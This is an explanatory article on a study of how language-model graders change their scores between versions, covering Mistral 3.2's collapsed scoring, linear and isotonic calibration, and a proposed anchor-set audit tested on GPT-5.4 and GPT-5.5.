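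Mistral 3.2 could still find faults. In a separate test, the models listed a proposal's defects without scoring it. Mistral 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 defects for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the clean ones, while Mistral 3.1 had listed more for the clean ones, 12.5 against 11.7. The new version was therefore slightly better at distinguishing flawed proposals from clean ones by their defects, but much worse at turning its assessment into a score. A teacher who read a few of its explanations would probably have been reassured.

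Mistral gave no warning in its announcement. In *Mistral-Small 3.2*, Willison (2025) called the release "a minor bump". Ollama, a service for running open models, repeats Mistral's statement that the update follows precise instructions better and should otherwise "match or slightly improve" on its predecessor.

Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped at least partly. The share of anchors given the most common score fell from 90% to 65%, and the SD of the scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for Mistral 3.1 with the original prompt. On 48 pieces of computer code, the scores didn't collapse, and the most common score made up only 31%. The fault therefore depends on the combination of weights, prompt and type of work.

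Other studies also find that models have trouble turning a judgment into a score. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query. They examined cases where a newer Gemini Flash model got a rating wrong that an older one had got right. The newer model's reasoning was sound but contradicted its score in 18% of these cases with a rubric-based prompt, and in fewer than 1% with a simpler prompt. Another model sorted the errors, and people checked only 50 of them.

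*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the numerical scale changes a model's scores, especially on tasks that call for judgment. Scores can also collapse into a narrow range without a version change. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models' scores for solutions to mathematics problems bunched near 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's open-weight models used much of the scale.

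When Mistral 3.2 scored the pool again, only 2.7% of its top 30% changed, compared with 38% for Mistral 3.1. Mistral 3.2 would look excellent on consistency checks, but its top 30% stayed nearly the same because the software broke the same ties in the same way.

Mistral has listed the model as deprecated since April 30, 2026, but its weights are public, so anyone who has them can still repeat the test.

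### Facts, defect notes and placebos

Two versions might give different scores because their knowledge differs. For example, Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the papers behind the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge explains the gap in scores, giving both versions the same information should close it.

Zhang and Yang therefore had phi-4, a model from another family, write a packet of five or six neutral facts about each proposal. For one proposal about decision-making algorithms, the facts included the four datasets the researchers planned to use. A placebo packet looked similar but contained only general statements about the field, such as what reinforcement learning is. The placebo added no information about the proposal, so any effect it had must come from the extra text itself.

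The table shows the size of the gap between versions, in SD, for the 128 proposals in this test. The test did not include Mistral.

| Information given to both versions | Qwen gap | Gemma gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Rubric and real facts | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Rubric and placebo | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed the gap by only 0.06 SD on average, which could be chance. The placebo did at least as well in both pairs, though its effect was statistically significant only for Qwen. There is therefore little reason to credit the facts themselves with any improvement.

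One result hints that knowledge matters a little. For papers that Qwen 3.6 recognised, the gap was 0.155 SD larger than for the others. Real facts cut this excess to 0.04 SD, while the placebo didn't reduce it. But Qwen recognised only 27 of the 96 papers, and those were older and better rated.

The facts were also a weak treatment, because Zhang and Yang had filtered out anything evaluative and the packets touched on only about 5% of the proposals' listed risks. To supply more relevant information, they added short defect notes based on those risks. The notes covered 29% of the risks, and the placebo was a note written for a different proposal.

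The defect notes seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. The planned test on both pairs together was inconclusive. A later comparison with the placebo notes looked significant, so Zhang and Yang fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the comparison with Mistral on 33 flawed proposals. The effect disappeared, which they call a null result, but the interval of −0.49 to 0.33 SD does not rule out a useful effect in either direction.

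The source of the notes is another weakness. Zhang and Yang describe the risks as verified by reviewers, but Ho and colleagues had instructed the model to extract limitations stated in the papers themselves. Researchers often admit to modest limitations and miss the serious ones. One defect note, for instance, was that a proposal left medical images to future work. We therefore don't know whether a good reviewer's actual objections would bring the versions into agreement.

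Wrong criticism swayed Qwen 3.5 more than Qwen 3.6. When a mismatched note was attached to a clean proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered the proposal's score by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 lowered it by 0.30.

### One formula for all the scores

If the gap remains, the next remedy is to convert old scores to the new scale. Sunkavalli tried a linear correction on essays, and Zhang and Yang fitted one to 24 anchor proposals. They required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, but it fell short for both Qwen and Gemma.

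For Gemma the formula was:

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

This turns an 8 into an acceptable 8.3, but a 3 into −4.2. Gemma 3 had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the anchors contained almost no information about the rest of the scale. An anchor set needs to cover a range of the old grader's scores as well as a range of quality.

Fitting the formula to a random sample of the wider pool worked better for Qwen. With 40 proposals, it typically removed 76% of the average gap, and with 80 it removed 81%. For Gemma, fitting it to 80 proposals typically removed only 25%.

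Correcting the average did little for individual scores. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted the formula to the whole pool, the SD of the differences between the two versions' scores fell only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Shifting every score by the same amount, estimated from 40 anchors, slightly increased Qwen's typical error, from 0.83 to 0.87 points. This could happen if many scores already matched, because the shift would introduce errors in them.

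Much of the remaining difference between the two Qwen versions is probably random. When both versions scored the pool again, the gaps between their scores on individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 with the original gaps, so roughly three quarters of the variation in those gaps came from chance. No formula could remove that chance variation, so the difference that remains is only weak evidence that Qwen changed its standards.

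Gemma is the convincing case because its gaps were largely repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81, so they depended on the proposal and not just on luck. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3. A multiplier above 1 could reproduce that change only if Gemma 3's scores already separated weak proposals from strong ones, and often they didn't.

Zhang and Yang also shortened 24 of the proposals with the largest Gemma gaps and, separately, removed their hedging and rhetoric. Neither edit changed the gap noticeably, so the versions seem to score the content differently.

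### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose running an audit on the anchor set before a new version scores any real work. It asks three questions, in this order:

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still discriminate? | More than half of the scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new version |
| Has the order changed? | τ between the versions is lower than each version's τ with itself | Rescore the work with the new version, or keep the old one |
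| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept decisions | Calibrate, using the anchors |

Separation is the difference between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. It rose from 1.88 to 3.17 with the new Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 with the new Gemma, but fell from 0.73 to 0.24 with the new Mistral.

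They estimate about 200 scoring requests but don't itemise them. Having each version score 48 anchors twice would take 192 requests, and their own trials used three rounds, or 288. About 24 anchors are enough for a healthy grader if the set deliberately includes both clean and flawed work. When they drew eight anchors at random, they couldn't calculate separation for 62% of the samples.

Separation alone is an unreliable way to detect a collapsed grader. Calculating it means dividing by a spread that is close to zero, so the result is unstable. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, separation flagged Mistral 3.2 only 51% of the time. Counting how often the grader gives its most common score is more reliable, and a teacher can do it without statistics.

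But the limit of one half on identical scores is too strict for some purposes. With the reworded prompt, Mistral 3.1 gave 60% of the anchors the same score, yet it separated clean from flawed proposals better than before. Human raters would also exceed the limit on a short scale, as they did in Guo's ICLR data, where more than half of their ratings were a 2 out of 4.

Most of the study followed plans that Zhang and Yang had fixed before collecting each batch of scores, but they formalised the audit's thresholds after seeing results for all three pairs. The fact that the audit catches Mistral is therefore not independent evidence that it works. They did check the limit for accept decisions, and found that any value from 2% to 12% would have led to the same choices.

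### A trial on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Zhang and Yang ran a better test by applying the thresholds to models that had played no part in setting them. They had dated snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, released about seven weeks apart, each score the 48 anchors three times. The frozen rule for this trial contained only the limits for separation and accept decisions, with no test of order and no limit on identical scores.

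| | 48 anchors | 220 proposals from the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.45 SD stricter | 0.73 SD stricter |
| Accept decisions that differ | 12.5% | 33% |
| Agreement on order (τ) | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The average score on the anchors fell from 5.96 to 5.25, with acceptance set at 6. Separation stayed high, at 3.11, so the rule didn't require withholding GPT-5.5. The versions disagreed on 6 of the 48 accept decisions, just enough to trigger calibration.

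The wider pool confirmed that the scores needed correcting, but by much more than the anchors had indicated. One likely reason is that half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed, so many were too far from the pass mark for a moderate shift in score to change the decision. An anchor set meant to predict changes in pass rates should include plenty of borderline work.

Zhang and Yang calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps to convert old scores into new ones and never reverses their order. This reduced disagreement on accept decisions from 33% to 19%. The gain is useful, but they calculated it after their planned measure, agreement on the top 30%, had shown no benefit. Calibration that preserves the order of scores can't improve that measure.

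The trial is also a limited test of the audit. A similar trial on the two DeepSeek models also led to the advice to calibrate, and it had no follow-up on the wider pool. Neither trial involved a collapsed grader or tested what happens when someone follows the advice to rescore.

The GPT shift also applies to only one prompt, and a change of wording can have a larger effect than a change of version. Ho and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of the sound proposals with a standard prompt and none with a prompt that told it to reject unless the evidence was clear.

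### Why Qwen fails the test of order

Qwen is the paper's main example of an origin change. Yet by the audit's own second question, its order changed too:

| Pair | Old version with itself (τ) | New version with itself (τ) | Old with new (τ) | Extra turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12 points |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 35 points |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 14 points |

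The first two columns come from scoring the pool twice with the same version, and they set a floor for how much the order changes by chance. All three pairs fall below that floor. Extra turnover is the share of the top 30% that the new version replaced, minus the average share that changed when a version rescored the pool.

The audit tests order before origin, so a Qwen user who followed it would rescore and never reach the advice to calibrate. The GPT pair would get the same result, because its τ on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 within them. Every pair with enough data for the order test fails it, so the full audit would not have recommended calibration for any of them.

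Zhang and Yang call Qwen "predominantly an origin change", which is reasonable if "predominantly" allows for some reordering. Rescoring with the same version would replace about 17 of the 66 proposals in Qwen's top 30%, and switching to the new version replaces about 8 more. For Gemma, the switch replaces about 23 more than rescoring would. The audit treats the two alike because it checks only whether τ is below the floor, not by how much. There is also no interval for the difference between 0.61 and 0.68, so chance may account for part of it.

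How to handle the change in Qwen depends on how the scores are used. Calibration can correct most of the average shift when comparing this year's average with last year's, but it won't help much with decisions about individual proposals. In a simulation of choosing the new Qwen's top 30%, calibrating on the anchors raised the match with a full rescore from 78% to 83%, while rescoring 80 to 150 proposals, combined with a statistical model, raised it to between 90% and 94%. The audit would be more practical with a minimum size for the change in order, based on how many altered decisions the user can accept.

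### The same models on computer code

None of these results concern student essays, and they may not carry over, since the results for proposals differed from those for the study's other material, 48 pieces of computer code. Half were correct solutions and half had a planted bug. Qwen's shift toward leniency, which was clear on proposals, shrank to only 0.08 SD on code. Gemma was 0.19 SD stricter, though the interval again included zero. Mistral 3.2, whose scores barely distinguished one proposal from another, separated good code from bad nearly as well as its predecessor but was 0.79 SD more lenient.

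Mistral 3.2 could grade code but not proposals, so auditing it on only one of them would have led to the wrong decision about using it for the other. Similarly, a school that scores both lab reports and literature essays would need a separate anchor set for each.
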